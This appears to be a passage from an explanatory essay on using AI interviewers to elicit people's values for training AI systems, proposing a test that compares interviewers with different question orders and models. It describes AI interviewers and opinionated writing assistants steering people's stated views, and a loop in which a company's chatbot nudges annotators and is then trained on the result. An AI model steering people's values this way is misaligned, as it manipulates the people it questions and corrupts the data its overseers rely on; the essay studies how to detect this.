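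An AI interviewer asks many such questions and adapts each one to the last answer. If it asks an annotator what she admires about plain speaking before it asks what could go wrong, she may settle on directness without noticing any pressure. An AI system with an opinion can influence her more. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues reported in 2023 that people who wrote about social media with an opinionated AI writing assistant tended to adopt its view in their text and in a survey afterwards.

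The interview is meant to influence people to some extent. A person who comes away with a clearer idea of what she cares about has changed, and Klingefjord and colleagues count it as a success that 70% of their participants said they had learned something about other people's values. A company therefore can't tell whether an interview steered people just by checking whether their views changed.

The company can compare interviewers who have equally good claims to be fair. Suppose one asks first about the benefits of directness, another asks first about the dangers of leaving things out, and both cover the same facts. A week later, the people they interviewed and a group that had no interview compare A and B with no AI present. If 50% of the group without an interview choose A, compared with 62% after one interview and 60% after the other, the interviews may have taught people something. If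 the figures after the two interviews are instead 62% and 41%, much of the result depends on which question came first, and the company has no good reason to treat either figure as a measure of what people value.

The test should also vary the AI model, because two sets of prompts given to the same model may both reflect its leanings. This matters most when a company uses its own chatbot as the interviewer. If the chatbot nudges people towards directness, and the company trains the next version on the values they express, that version will lean further towards directness. When it conducts the next round of interviews, the results would seem to confirm those of the previous round.
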